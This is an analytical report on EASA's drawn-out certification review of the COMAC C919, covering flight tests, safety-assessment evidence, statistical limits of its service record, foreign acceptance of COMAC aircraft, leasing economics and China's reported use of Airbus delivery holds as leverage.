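COMAC had hoped to receive its European certificate in 2025. Guillermet ended that hope in the April 2025 interview with the French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle (James, *Comac's C919 will not be certified in Europe*). He said EASA had officially told COMAC that 2025 was impossible and that certification should come "within three to six years", or between 2028 and 2031. EASA still had to validate the design and its components and carry out test flights, according to the Reuters report of the interview in Business Recorder. Guillermet also praised the resources COMAC was putting into the work and said he had no doubt it would succeed.

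Guillermet's three-year range is wide for a finished aircraft that was already carrying passengers. It suggests that EASA still did not know how many problems it would find in the evidence. Tytgat had told Reuters the year before that the C919 was "too new for us to know how easy or difficult it will be".

### What EASA has confirmed, and what unnamed sources have added

EASA told Reuters in January 2026 that it had carried out "validation activities" on the C919, including test flights, according to Aviation Voice's *EASA pilots perform COMAC C919 certification test flights in Shanghai*. Nearly everything else published about those flights comes from unnamed sources, most of whom spoke to Hong Kong's South China Morning Post.

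Air Data News reports that two EASA pilots flew a C919 from Shanghai's Pudong airport in November 2025. According to Australian Aviation's *China's C919 narrow-body jet undergoes European flight tests*, one source said the Europeans had found the aircraft "good and safe" apart from some teething problems. Aviation A2Z (2026) reports minor findings in the software that governs how the crew and the aircraft interact, and no need for hardware changes.

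Air Data News, again citing the Hong Kong paper's sources, reported that by April 2026 EASA had technicians and pilots in Shanghai almost permanently and was asking for more flights. In July, two sources said the pilots had found "no major hardware risks" and the flights were coming to an end, according to *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). The article places the flights in the third of the four steps, and the sources warned that certification was not imminent.

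The July report is encouraging, but there are reasons not to rely on it. The word "hardware" excludes software, which is where the earlier findings were. The sources described deliberate spins as well as stalls, but the airworthiness code for large airliners requires only stall tests, so part of that account is imprecise. Similar sources have been too optimistic before. In 2024, the South China Morning Post's *China’s C919 edges closer to EU landing as regulators give ‘positive’ feedback* cited a person with knowledge of the process, who said that a visiting EASA delegation had given "positive feedback" and that Chinese officials were more optimistic about a certificate in 2025. In April 2025, Guillermet ruled out certification that year. People close to the Chinese side may describe the mood of a meeting accurately but still predict the certification date poorly.

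*Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026), which the consultancy Tianlux published on 20 November, still describes European validation as a multi-year process that is under way. EASA has not publicly replaced Guillermet's estimate.

### What test pilots cannot check

A test pilot can find out whether the C919 stalls gently, whether its warnings make sense and whether a crew can control it after an engine failure. But much of what could make an airliner dangerous depends on failures too rare to show up in test flights, so EASA has to look for those by reviewing documents.

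The main document is the system safety assessment. Engineers list what each system does, work out what would happen if it stopped or gave a wrong output, and grade the consequences. For the most severe consequences, they must show that no single failure can cause them and that any combination of failures that could is extremely improbable. They must also look for hidden causes that several failures could share, since two computers meant to back each other up are not independent if they use the same power supply.

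A typical fly-by-wire airliner has three sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and its computers ignore whichever one disagrees with the other two. This works well when one sensor fails. But if ice freezes two of them at the same wrong angle, the computers will reject the only sensor that still works, and the stall protection may push the nose down when the aircraft is in no danger of stalling. A reviewer can ask about this failure in an afternoon, even though a pilot could fly the aircraft for years without encountering it, and the manufacturer should have the analysis ready.

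The C919's many Western components only partly help it gain approval. Its engines and avionics come from suppliers such as GE, Safran and Honeywell, whose products EASA knows well. But the problem of the frozen sensors lies in how COMAC connected the parts and programmed the computers to use them.

EASA examines these matters closely even when the FAA has already certified the aircraft. It keeps a list of subjects that deserve special attention in large aeroplanes, including American ones that it validates. The December 2025 revision (EASA, 2025) added system safety requirements and multicore processors. A multicore processor runs several programs at once, and one program can delay another by competing for the same memory, which can be dangerous if the delayed program is moving a control surface. Since EASA checks American work on system safety, it will not accept Chinese work without checking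 it too.

EASA reviews software by sampling rather than reading every line. A reviewer would normally pick some requirements, trace each one through the design and code to the tests, and check that reviews took place on the recorded dates. If this evidence is complete and consistent, the reviewer gains confidence in the rest. Otherwise, the reviewer examines a larger sample, and COMAC may have to repair the evidence for a whole system. Using DO-178B, the older software standard, does not disqualify the C919, but EASA has to decide whether any differences from the current standard matter for this aircraft.

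EASA's expectations have also been changing. It counted the Boeing 737 MAX among the major certification projects it completed in 2017. After the two crashes, it ran a project to learn from them, which it closed in 2024 with new guidance on development assurance and human performance, according to EASA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024* (2025). The C919's review therefore resumed while the agency was tightening its expectations in the areas where a newcomer would probably have the most trouble.

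The C919's design can also change while EASA is reviewing it. Manufacturers keep modifying aircraft after certification to fix faults or make production easier, and the CAAC can approve these changes before EASA has seen them. Tytgat expected "a big work to reconnect" and to learn "what the plane looks like today". A much larger change may come with China's own CJ-1000A engine, which could receive CAAC approval in 2027 or 2028, according to Guancha's *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (2026). Fitting it would count as a major design change, and engineers would have to verify the structural loads, the airflow over the wing and the engine's compatibility with the flight controls again. A European certificate for the current CFM-powered C919 would not automatically cover that version.

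Finally, EASA has to be satisfied that COMAC can deal with safety problems once the aircraft is in service. Airliners of every make develop problems that nobody foresaw. In 2024 EASA issued 296 airworthiness directives, which are mandatory orders to inspect, repair or change an aircraft or part. It also issued 20 emergency directives and adopted 153 from foreign authorities. For the C919, the CAAC would normally issue the original directive, based on COMAC's analysis. So EASA needs to know that COMAC collects reports from airlines, finds causes quickly and passes on what it learns.

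The first deep maintenance checks give European regulators some evidence of how the C919 is holding up in service. *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026) reports that China Southern finished its first "C-check" of a C919 at the end of May 2026. Mechanics spent three weeks and 6,000 working hours inspecting the aircraft item by item and disconnecting some components for testing. Airlines usually do this every 18 to 24 months, or after 4,000 to 6,000 flight hours or flights. The checks can show whether parts are wearing as COMAC predicted and, if they aren't, how COMAC responds. They come too early to reveal much about metal fatigue, because an airliner's structure has to last for tens of thousands of flights.

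### Why three good years are not enough

When Guillermet's estimate came out, *China's C919 stuck on tarmac in Europe as certification timeline extended* quoted the aviation analyst Li Hanming as saying that the aircraft's reliability and safety "have to be proven by more flights". More flights do help, but showing that the most serious failures are rare enough would take more of them than any regulator could wait for, as a simple calculation shows.

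If every flight independently carries the same small chance *p* of a fatal accident, the chance of making *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). The 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is the value of *p* above which a clean record would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so after *n* flights with no fatal accident, the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

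For the C919's 42,000 flights up to April 2026, this gives the bound of one in 14,000 mentioned earlier. COMAC had delivered 37 aircraft by July, and if each made five flights a day from May onwards, the fleet would have reached roughly 80,000 flights by early December. Rounding that up generously to 100,000 gives a bound of one in 33,000.

Airliners worldwide have had roughly one fatal accident per five million flights in recent years. The upper bound on the C919's rate is 150 times higher, so regulators can't yet tell from its record whether it is an excellent airliner or one they would ground.

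The flying record is even further from showing that the aircraft meets the design target. At two hours a flight, 100,000 flights make 200,000 flight hours, which puts the upper bound on the accident rate at one in about 67,000 hours. The target is for each kind of catastrophic failure to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators have traditionally assumed about a hundred such kinds per aircraft, so all of them together should cause an accident no more than once in ten million hours. The upper bound from the flying record is 150 times that rate.

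The table shows how much accident-free flying is needed to support each claim with 95 percent confidence, assuming every aircraft makes five two-hour flights a day.

| Claim | Flying needed without a single such event | Time for 37 aircraft | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one fatal accident in 100,000 flights | 300,000 flights | 4.4 years | 2 months |
| At most one fatal accident in 5 million flights | 15 million flights | 222 years | 8 years |
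| At most one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 22,000 years | 820 years |

Passenger totals make the C919's safety record sound stronger than it is, because a flight carrying 150 people counts as only one trial of the aircraft. China Eastern's C919s had carried more than 2.45 million people in a little over 40,000 flight hours by December 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China Eastern Airlines launches world's first C919 flight simulator* (2025).

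The C919's years in service are good evidence about common faults. A defect that appears once in 5,000 flights would have turned up about eight times by April 2026, and the CAAC and COMAC should know about it. Records of harmless incidents would therefore be more useful to EASA than the absence of crashes. But a rare combination of failures may not have occurred yet. The 737 MAX flew passengers for about 17 months before its first fatal crash, with the dangerous software on board from the first day.

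### The ARJ21 and the missing American application

The United States planned to build trust in Chinese certificates through COMAC's earlier regional jet, the ARJ21 (now the C909). The FAA was to carry out a "shadow" evaluation while the CAAC certified the jet. In a shadow evaluation, American engineers follow a live project to see how a foreign regulator sets requirements, which tests it attends, how it responds to poor results, and whether it ever refuses a manufacturer's request.

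The subject of such an exercise is the regulator. If the CAAC had done well, the FAA could have accepted more of its findings on the next aircraft. China was counting on this when it launched the C919 in 2008, according to a press report copied into the online forum thread *COMAC C919*. It expected the shadow evaluation to lead soon to an agreement covering airliners, and the agreement to lead to FAA validation of the C919. (The general treaty of 2005 already existed. What China lacked was a working arrangement for aircraft of this size.)

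The ARJ21 then ran years late. The CAAC certified it in December 2014, and it entered service in 2016. By then the C919's design was largely settled, and COMAC had been working towards Chinese certification for six years without knowing what the FAA would accept. The CAAC and the FAA did not sign their procedures until October 2017.

The ARJ21 never received an American certificate. A successful shadow evaluation would not have provided one, since the aircraft would still have needed its own validation. The FAA does not appear to have published its conclusions about the CAAC, so outsiders have to infer them from what it signed afterwards. The 2017 procedures gave China a route to validation, which the FAA is unlikely to have offered if it thought the CAAC incapable. But they came with a list of subjects where the FAA still wanted more confidence, and that list covered most of the code for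 large airliners. The shadow evaluation seems to have produced partial trust, and too late to shape the C919.

There is no public sign that COMAC has used the route. Guillermet said in April 2025 that the company was not pursuing FAA approval. ChinaTravelNews' *EU to certify China's C919 in 3-6 years* (2025) reported a few weeks later that the FAA had not started certifying the aircraft. COMAC may have approached the FAA confidentially, but the FAA would need far more than that to begin a technical review. So the FAA has not rejected the C919 on technical grounds. The House committee report of November 2026 urged the agency to refuse Chinese aircraft, but COMAC had apparently not applied for approval of the C919.

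COMAC probably has both commercial and political reasons for not seeking American approval. Under the US–China procedures, an aircraft is expected to have some interest from American buyers, and AVweb's *US, China Move To Accept Aircraft Certification* judged in 2017 that the C919 lacked the performance to compete with the 737 MAX and A320neo except for sales to Chinese airlines. An application would also take years of work and could fail because of a dispute between the two governments that had nothing to do with the aircraft. European approval offers COMAC much of the same prestige with less of that risk. Politics therefore probably matters a good deal in the American case, but mainly by discouraging COMAC from applying.

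### Why the European review is taking so long

One reason is that these reviews are slow. EASA spent five years certifying the Airbus A321XLR, a longer-range version of a family it had known for decades, and finished in July 2024. Five years from COMAC's restart would be November 2028, which is within Guillermet's range. This comparison makes EASA's pace on the C919 look somewhat better than it is, because Airbus was still developing its aircraft for much of that time, while COMAC's was finished. According to Avioradar, Western aircraft are usually certified one to two years after their first flight.

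But quick approvals depend on trust between authorities, and EASA has little experience with the CAAC on large jets. According to the report in the forum thread, if EASA was satisfied with the CAAC's work on the C919, it would routinely recognise the CAAC's certificates for later Chinese aircraft. That gives EASA a good reason to take longer over the C919.

A second likely cause is incomplete or awkward evidence. The C919 is COMAC's first large airliner, and COMAC prepared its evidence for a Chinese regulator, using an older software standard. EASA was absent for part of that time. Gaps would therefore be normal, but the only direct evidence of them comes from unnamed sources who described minor software findings, and Guillermet had only praise for COMAC's effort in public. Unresolved problems with the documents would explain how the certificate could still be a long way off even though a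 pilot liked the aircraft in July, but so would an ordinary backlog of analyses awaiting review.

EASA may also be short of staff. It wrote in its 2024 report that limited resources were causing waiting times in several areas where it approves foreign organisations, and that such waits can lead to withdrawn or rejected applications. These approvals are for companies such as repair shops and training schools, not aircraft designs. On certification projects, which are closer to the C919's case, EASA spent 86 percent of the hours it had planned in 2024 and 79 percent in 2023, against a target of at least 95 percent. Too few engineers could cause that shortfall, but so could applicants who deliver their evidence late. If the reports of a near-permanent team in Shanghai are right, EASA seems to have found staff for this project by 2026.

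Chinese commentators suspect that Europe also has commercial reasons for delay. ChinaTravelNews accepts that there are technical barriers but calls the estimate of three to six years a "strategic buffer" for Europe. It points out that the CAAC certified the aircraft in 2022 and that Chinese airlines have flown it since 2023. Guillermet acknowledged that a European certificate would help COMAC expand in Africa and Asia, where many countries model their procedures on Europe's. Every year of delay therefore protects Airbus and Boeing well beyond Europe. China apparently sees the delay similarly, since NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reported that Airbus deliveries were held up because of Europe's slowness.

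The motive is real, but by ChinaTravelNews' own figures it was weak in the short run. ChinaTravelNews projected 18 C919s for 2025, against 654 jets of the A320neo family and 448 of the 737 MAX. Chinese airlines had ordered more than 300 C919s, and COMAC had delivered 37 by July 2026. The remaining orders would take nearly 15 years to fill at 18 a year, and five years even at 50 a year. Tytgat said in 2024 that no European airline had asked EASA to hurry. With a certificate in 2025, the C919 would have taken hardly any sales from Airbus that year, although foreign airlines and leasing companies might have become more willing to order it for the 2030s.

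Europe also has commercial reasons both to approve the C919 and to delay it. Airbus sells many aircraft in China, and Tang (2026), in *EU isn’t just selling aircraft to China. It’s helping strengthen a competitor*, interprets China Eastern's large Airbus orders, placed after the European delays, as leverage. A European official concerned only with Airbus might well want the C919 approved sooner.

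EASA could still be obstructing the C919 quietly by asking COMAC more questions than it would ask Airbus. The agreement forbids special conditions stricter than those for a similar European aircraft, so China could complain if it could identify one. Outsiders could check for obstruction using EASA's list of open issues and the dates on which it raised them, but EASA and COMAC keep that correspondence private. The pandemic, the late restart and a first review of an unfamiliar regulator are enough to explain a delay until about 2028. If COMAC has answered the questions by then and EASA keeps raising new ones without identifying a defect, the Chinese suspicion of obstruction will be much harder to dismiss.

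## Where can the C919 be sold and flown without Western approval?

Europe's delay has had little effect on COMAC's sales so far, because the company can't build enough C919s for its existing Chinese customers. On 7 December 2026, the opening day of the Zhuhai air show, Chinese buyers placed firm orders for another 210, according to Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026).

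Leasing companies, which buy aircraft and rent them to airlines, placed 150 of those orders. SPDB Financial Leasing, an arm of Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, ordered 100, and BOC Financial Leasing, an arm of the Bank of China, ordered 50. BOC Financial Leasing had never bought a Chinese-built airliner before, according to Global Times' *COMAC wins 200-plus C919, C909 aircraft orders* (2026). Air China and Sichuan Airlines each ordered 20 of a version for high-altitude airports. Donghai Group, which owns Donghai Airlines in Shenzhen and Greater Bay Airlines in Hong Kong, ordered the other 20.

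Chinese airlines had already ordered more than 300 C919s, so the order book now stands above 500.

### Deliveries and demand at home

Published delivery totals differ mainly because they were counted on different dates. COMAC had delivered 37 C919s by July 2026. *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (Global Times, 2026) gives a total of 43 by the end of September, based on data from the Chinese firm Flight Master. China Eastern had 17, China Southern 13, Air China 12 and COMAC Express one. Flight Master counted 11 deliveries in the first nine months of 2026. The aviation data company Cirium counted 12 to the three big airlines by the time of the Zhuhai show, which would bring the total to about 44.

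| Period | C919s delivered | What COMAC or its customers had expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 16 | First delivery in 2016 |
| 2025 | 16 | 75 (COMAC's original target) |
| 2026, up to 7 December | 12 | 33 (the three big state airlines) |

(The figure for 2022 to 2024 is the September total minus the later deliveries.) Supply problems, including American export controls on the engines, caused most of the shortfall.

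*What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, published by the aviation research firm CAPA on 3 December, reports a steeper fall of 35 percent in COMAC's deliveries. C919 deliveries alone fell 25 percent, from 16 to 12, with three weeks of the year left. CAPA's figure covers the whole company rather than C919 production, so it presumably includes the smaller C909, and it may also compare different months.

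Chinese demand for single-aisle jets far exceeds COMAC's current output. The company expects Chinese airlines to take 7,300 new ones between 2026 and 2045, or 365 a year, and its 16 deliveries in 2025 equal about 4 percent of that annual figure. Boeing and Airbus, which also have an interest in large forecasts, expect China to need about 9,000 new jets of all sizes by 2045, close to COMAC's estimate of 9,706. To win a third of the single-aisle market, COMAC would have to deliver about 120 aircraft a year, far more than it ever has.

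The home market is also large enough to make the C919 cheaper to build. ITIF cites Wright's law, a 1936 rule of thumb that the labour needed to build an aircraft falls by about 20 percent each time total production doubles. Four doublings would take COMAC from 44 aircraft to 704, and each C919 would then need about 41 percent of today's labour (0.8 to the fourth power). Chinese airlines could create enough demand for that by choosing the C919 for a tenth of their forecast single-aisle purchases. But the rule does not cover parts that COMAC buys from other companies, and only 14 of the C919's 82 suppliers are Chinese.

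COMAC could keep producing aircraft for decades without making money. Boeing estimated that it would have to sell 1,900 787s to break even, ITIF reports, and COMAC has declared losses of at least $3 billion since it was founded. A private company in that position would probably need exports. COMAC's state owner can cover the losses for as long as it wants the industry, and the government can steer Chinese airlines towards the aircraft. CAPA also concludes that Chinese demand could sustain production even if COMAC had little success abroad.

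The airlines fly their C919s almost as often as comparable jets. Between January and September 2026, each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day, against 3.7 for the A320. The C919 fleet served 125 domestic routes over that period and made 4,197 flights in August.

### What flies abroad, and who flies it

By November 2026, COMAC aircraft had flown commercially to 12 countries, according to Wu. That count includes C909s as well as C919s, and flights by Chinese airlines as well as foreign ones, so it is weak evidence that anyone abroad has accepted the C919.

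Chinese airlines operate scheduled C919 flights to two places outside mainland China. China Eastern and Air China serve Hong Kong, and Air China has flown daily to Ulaanbaatar since August. A China Southern C919 also flew non-stop from Urumqi to Dubai for the November 2025 air show, where Gulf airlines kept placing their large orders with Airbus and Boeing. All these flights rely on Chinese certificates, which a host country has to recognise for a visiting aircraft.

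Foreign airlines offer flights only on the C909, which has 78 to 97 seats. Three of them have nine aircraft between them.

- **TransNusa (Indonesia)** had five by late 2025 and has flown the type since April 2023, with the backing of a Chinese leasing company. It used C909s to build up its Jakarta–Kuala Lumpur route to five return flights a day, then switched the route to the larger Airbus A321.
- **Lao Airlines** has had two since April 2025 on a dry lease, which means that it rents the aircraft alone and is responsible for flying and maintaining them. On domestic routes each makes up to eight flights a day.
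- **VietJet (Vietnam)** has two on a wet lease. Chengdu Airlines, a Chinese carrier that COMAC backs, supplies the aircraft with their crews and maintenance and keeps operational control. They serve Con Dao, an island with a runway only 1,800 metres long.

VietJet sells the tickets, but a Chinese airline does the flying, so foreign airlines really operate only seven of the nine.

Few C909s have gone abroad, although the aircraft has been in service since 2016. COMAC had delivered 186 by the aircraft's tenth anniversary in June 2026 (李, 2026, *柬埔寨国家航空与中国商飞签署20架C909飞机购机协议*), so about 5 percent had gone to foreign airlines, even counting the wet lease. That share should rise, because Air Cambodia ordered 20 in July and expected the first in the second half of 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *Air Cambodia orders 20 Chinese-built C909 regional jets*). Wu's 20 November count did not yet include any at Air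 Cambodia.

No foreign airline had put a C919 into service by then.

### Acceptance one country at a time

Many other regulators could base their own decisions on FAA or EASA approval. Without it, the CAAC and COMAC have had to approach each country separately, with results that so far vary a good deal in legal weight.

| Place | What the authorities have done | What it means for the C919 |
|---|---|---|
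| Indonesia | Approved TransNusa's operation of the C909 | Nothing yet |
| Laos | Issued a type acceptance certificate for the C909 before April 2025 | Nothing yet |
| Brunei | Accepted the C909's airworthiness | Nothing yet |
| Vietnam | Added China to the countries whose type certificates it accepts for imports (2025) | An airline may apply to import one |
| Hong Kong and Macau | Agreed to accept the CAAC's type certificates (April 2026) | Local airlines can register it, subject to any extra local requirements |
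| Cambodia | Signed a memorandum with COMAC (July 2026) | No acceptance announced |
| Thailand | Signed a memorandum with the CAAC (November 2026) | A framework for accepting it later |

Indonesia's check of an aircraft in use is the best documented. According to Wu, the airline TransNusa had to carry out emergency evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights. These exercises mostly test the airline, showing whether its crew can empty the cabin quickly and whether it can keep to a schedule. Indonesia still depended on the CAAC to check for rare failures in the design.

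A 2016 decree limited Vietnam's aircraft imports to types certified by the FAA, EASA or Vietnam's own authority, according to VietnamPlus' *More types of aircraft permitted for import into Vietnam*. Decree 89 of 2025 added the authorities of Brazil, Canada, Russia, Britain and China, as VietNamNet's *Vietnam opens skies to Chinese aircraft under new import rule* reported. The Ministry of Construction, which oversees aviation, argued that the old rule kept airlines from buying aircraft made in other technically advanced countries. The first aircraft imported under the new rules came from COMAC, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins.

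The Vietnamese regulator planned to treat leased COMAC aircraft differently depending on who operated them. For a wet lease, it would recognise each aircraft's existing airworthiness certification and assess the foreign operator, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. For a dry lease, it would add the type to the Vietnamese airline's operating certificate and issue a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft. VietJet's wet lease therefore left more of the responsibility with China. It was an easy way to try the C909, but it showed little about whether Vietnam would put a COMAC aircraft on its own register.

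The decree is not specific to the C909. Since the C919 also has a Chinese type certificate, a Vietnamese airline could now apply to import one without waiting for European approval.

Hong Kong and Macau have gone furthest in accepting Chinese type certificates. Under the *Cooperation Arrangement on Mutual Acceptance of Type Certificates*, which the CAAC signed with Hong Kong's HKCAD and Macau's AACM on 30 April 2026, the two smaller authorities "shall accept" a Chinese type certificate as though they had done the evaluation, testing and inspection themselves. They may still add local requirements, assess the CAAC's ability to certify aircraft and issue their own safety orders. The arrangement excludes certificates that the CAAC issued by validating a foreign design, so it helps COMAC but not Airbus or Boeing. Greater Bay Airlines could use it to become the first operator of a C919 registered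 outside mainland China, if Donghai Group assigns it some of the 20 aircraft. That would not be a foreign acceptance, because Hong Kong is part of China.

Cambodia's aviation regulator signed its memorandum with COMAC, not the CAAC, according to *Cambodia, China's COMAC Sign Strategic Cooperation MoU to Strengthen Civil Aviation Sector* (2026), a report by the state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse. This makes the memorandum weaker than some accounts suggest. Wu calls it an agreement between China and Cambodia and lists it among the CAAC's bilateral agreements. The news agency's report lists technology transfer, staff training, airport maintenance and technical help. Xinhua, citing COMAC, adds airworthiness certification. A small regulator does need to learn about a new aircraft from its manufacturer, but taking training and assistance from the company whose product it has to judge is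 awkward, especially when the national airline has just ordered 20 of the aircraft.

Thailand dealt with the Chinese regulator instead. On 24 August, the Thai aviation authority held talks in Shanghai on a draft memorandum that would set up a framework for future cooperation (CAAT 2026). Thailand was then still preparing its standards and procedures for accepting COMAC's type certificates. Wu reports that the two authorities signed the memorandum on 9 November, and that it covers the acceptance of CAAC-approved products but leaves the final decision to each country's regulator. The memorandum is therefore a step towards registering a C919 in Thailand, but does not yet permit it.

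These acceptances add much less evidence about safety than one would expect from their number. Before Vietnam changed its law, its regulator sent a delegation to Shanghai from 15 to 24 January to talk to COMAC and the CAAC, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam's Vietjet first to operate Chinese COMAC aircraft*. In ten days, a delegation can judge whether a foreign regulator is competent and organised, but it has little time to trace software requirements through to their tests. If the CAAC overlooked a fault in the C909's design, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam probably accepted the same fault. An EASA approval would count for more than several of these acceptances because EASA examines part of the evidence itself.

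### Why legal permission may not be enough

An airline that may legally buy a C919 still has to decide whether it wants one. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar* (Chen, 2026) reports that Bryan Foong, who runs the airline business of Malaysia Airlines' parent company, called Western certification the "preferred milestone" in an interview. He had no doubt that EASA would eventually approve the aircraft and thought opportunities for it might come in 2035 or later.

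Foong wanted an aircraft that Malaysia "and other countries that we fly to" would accept, and he said that many of them rely on the two Western agencies' assessments. Legally, those countries would normally have to recognise a Malaysian certificate of airworthiness for a visiting C919. But an airline plans its routes years ahead and doesn't want to spend that time arguing with foreign officials about recognition. It may also want to sell the aircraft later to an airline in one of those countries. These concerns matter less to an airline that flies mostly domestic routes, as Lao Airlines does with its C909s.

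Leasing companies have a stronger reason to care where the C919 is approved, because their profit depends on the aircraft's value when the first lease ends. If an airline goes bankrupt, the lessor has to take the aircraft back and find another customer, often in another country. It can lease an A320 almost anywhere, but at present it could lease a C919 only in China and perhaps a few neighbouring countries. Customers elsewhere would first have to persuade their own regulators to approve the aircraft.

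As a made-up example, suppose a lessor pays $50 million for an aircraft, rents it out for ten years and wants a return of 7 percent a year. If it expects to sell the aircraft for $25 million at the end, it has to charge about $5.3 million a year in rent. If the narrower market for a C919 halves that resale price, the rent has to rise to about $6.2 million, or 17 percent more. COMAC could bring the rent back down to $5.3 million by cutting the purchase price by about $6.4 million, or 13 percent.

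A manufacturer that does not need a commercial profit can partly make up for the missing approval by discounting the aircraft. But a discount will not help if a lessor cannot estimate the resale value at all and so refuses to buy at any price. Wu expects international lessors to need confidence in the C919's resale value before they buy.

The 150 orders from Chinese lessors do not show that this problem has gone away, because SPDB and BOC can place their aircraft with Chinese airlines and so depend much less on foreign acceptance. These lessors could also give COMAC a way into foreign markets, since a Chinese lessor already backed TransNusa's C909s. If a foreign airline leases a C919 from a Chinese bank, most of the resale risk stays in China.

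There is less evidence that insurers are an obstacle. Three South-East Asian airlines sell international or domestic flights on the C909, which, like the C919, has no FAA or EASA certificate, and they could hardly do so without insurance. Insurers still have a plausible reason to charge more for an aircraft with a short record, few spare parts and a regulator they know less well, and they could make Western approval a condition of cover. Airlines and insurers rarely publish premiums, so it is hard to tell how much the missing certificates add to them.

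### What the missing approvals have cost so far

The three big Chinese airlines were 21 aircraft short of what they expected in 2026, and a foreign customer would have had to wait behind them or take aircraft from them. COMAC has therefore probably lost almost no C919 exports purely because of the missing approvals. Any larger loss would be in orders for the 2030s.

Vietnam comes closest to a test of this because its law no longer blocks the C919. If Vietnamese airlines still have none in several years, the law won't be the reason. But a lack of sales will tell us little while COMAC has no aircraft to spare. VietJet also has a large Airbus fleet, with pilots and mechanics trained for it, and a second type would need its own training, tools and spare parts even if every regulator had approved it.

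The C909 is a rough guide to how a COMAC airliner sells abroad without Western approval when production is less of a problem. After ten years and 186 deliveries, it has won a few small customers and one larger order abroad. These sales show that a COMAC airliner can be sold abroad without Western certificates, but they don't isolate the effect of approval, because the C909 also competes with aircraft such as Embraer's E190-E2, which the Singaporean airline Scoot flies. The C919 will face harder competition from the A320neo and 737 MAX, which have far larger fleets and support networks.

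Support after the sale may matter as much to an airline as the certificate. COMAC sent engineers to Indonesia and Laos months before the first C909s arrived, to prepare documents and tools and help with the local regulators' paperwork. COMAC's own magazine, *Jetliner*, reported that VietJet's two aircraft had a dispatch reliability of 99.92 percent up to mid-October 2025, meaning technical faults very rarely stopped a flight from leaving. That figure is excellent, but COMAC had engineers on site to look after just two aircraft. It could not give the same attention to a hundred C919s in 20 countries without building a much larger spare-parts and repair network.

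An airline may also take EASA's certificate as a sign that COMAC can investigate faults and issue repairs promptly, since EASA checks this before approving the aircraft. The certificate could therefore make the C919's support look more dependable and raise its resale value at the same time, and sales figures alone would not separate these effects. Contract terms would be better evidence. If foreign lessors start signing orders that take effect only once EASA approves the C919, the missing certificate was clearly holding them back. If they still ask for large discounts or wait for a bigger fleet after EASA approves it, their main worry was probably support or resale value.

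## Has aircraft approval become a bargaining tool?

A European certificate would make the C919 easier to sell abroad, so China has a reason to seek one through political pressure as well as engineering. It may have applied such pressure in early 2026, when about 20 finished Airbus jets could not enter service in China. The United States had already stopped exports of the C919's engines for several weeks in 2025, during a dispute over minerals. In November 2026, a US House committee recommended that the FAA certify no aircraft made in China, mostly for reasons that had little to do with safety.

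### The Airbus jets that China held up

Airbus delivered fewer airliners in the first quarter of 2026 than in any first quarter since 2009. Its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, told investors on 28 April that an "administrative topic" had held up almost 20 aircraft bound for China. He said the problem was over and that Airbus would deliver the aircraft in the second quarter. According to Reuters, the finance chief, Thomas Toepfer, said inventory had grown by about $5.82 billion in the first quarter, mainly because of the halt in deliveries to China.

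Those facts come from Airbus's own executives, but the connection with the C919 comes from unnamed sources. The French newspaper La Tribune first reported the standoff on 11 May. On 26 May, Bloomberg reported that, to signal impatience with EASA, the CAAC had spent several months delaying the final approval a new Airbus needs to enter China and start flying. Airbus, EASA, the CAAC and COMAC did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not verify the story at first. By early June, Reuters had two sources of its own, who said China had "appeared" to be putting pressure on the European regulators, according to its article *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026).

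EASA responded to the Bloomberg report by saying that its work on the C919 was "progressing with the full cooperation" of COMAC and the Chinese authorities. In that response, it neither confirmed nor denied that China had used the Airbus jets as leverage.

The reported motive is probably right. Three news organisations found sources who described it, and a paperwork problem would be an odd reason for a long halt to imports from a manufacturer that has supplied China for decades. But the organisations may have relied on some of the same sources, and the word "appeared" suggests that at least some of those sources were inferring the motive.

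China could do this because it is the State of Registry for aircraft that join its airlines, so each one needs Chinese approval before it can carry passengers. If the CAAC had thought the jets unsafe, the EU–China agreement would have required it to give Europe a written explanation. Neither Airbus's executives nor the press reports mentioned a safety complaint. If there was none, the CAAC withheld a safety approval for a reason unrelated to safety. Calling the issue "administrative" meant that neither side had to discuss this in public.

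The financial damage was smaller than some accounts suggest. Tang writes that the hold left about €5 billion of completed aircraft undelivered, but that is roughly Toepfer's figure for the whole inventory build-up. At ITIF's price of $111 million each, twenty A320neos would be worth about $2.2 billion, so either the group included several larger jets or other delays added to the total. The hold also delayed Airbus's sales rather than cancelling them, and financing $5.82 billion for three months at 5 percent interest costs about $73 million.

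Airbus then began delivering the held aircraft to Chinese airlines. It delivered 81 jets in May, up from 51 in May 2025, and industry sources attributed part of the increase to the release of these aircraft. The hold had also hurt China, because its airlines had waited months for jets they had ordered.

### Did the pressure change EASA's schedule?

Nothing public shows that it did. EASA's pilots were flying the C919 in November 2025, before the first-quarter hold. Guillermet's estimate of a certificate between 2028 and 2031 still stands, and people close to the flight tests still said in July 2026 that certification was not imminent.

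The hold also ended without a visible concession. By 28 April, Airbus considered the matter closed, and EASA had not announced a new date or a lighter review. EASA could have promised something privately, such as more staff, and reports that month described an almost permanent European team in Shanghai. But the agency would probably have needed such a team for the flight tests anyway.

Extra staff would be a harmless concession because they would shorten the review without removing any of it. It would be dangerous for EASA to close a difficult question before COMAC had supplied the evidence. Outsiders could not easily tell which had happened, since EASA does not publish its list of open issues.

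This uncertainty is also bad for COMAC, which wants EASA's certificate largely because it convinces people. If EASA certified the C919 in 2027, a year ahead of its own estimate, airlines and other regulators would wonder whether the Airbus jets had influenced the decision. The certificate would then be less convincing unless EASA published how it had resolved the main technical questions.

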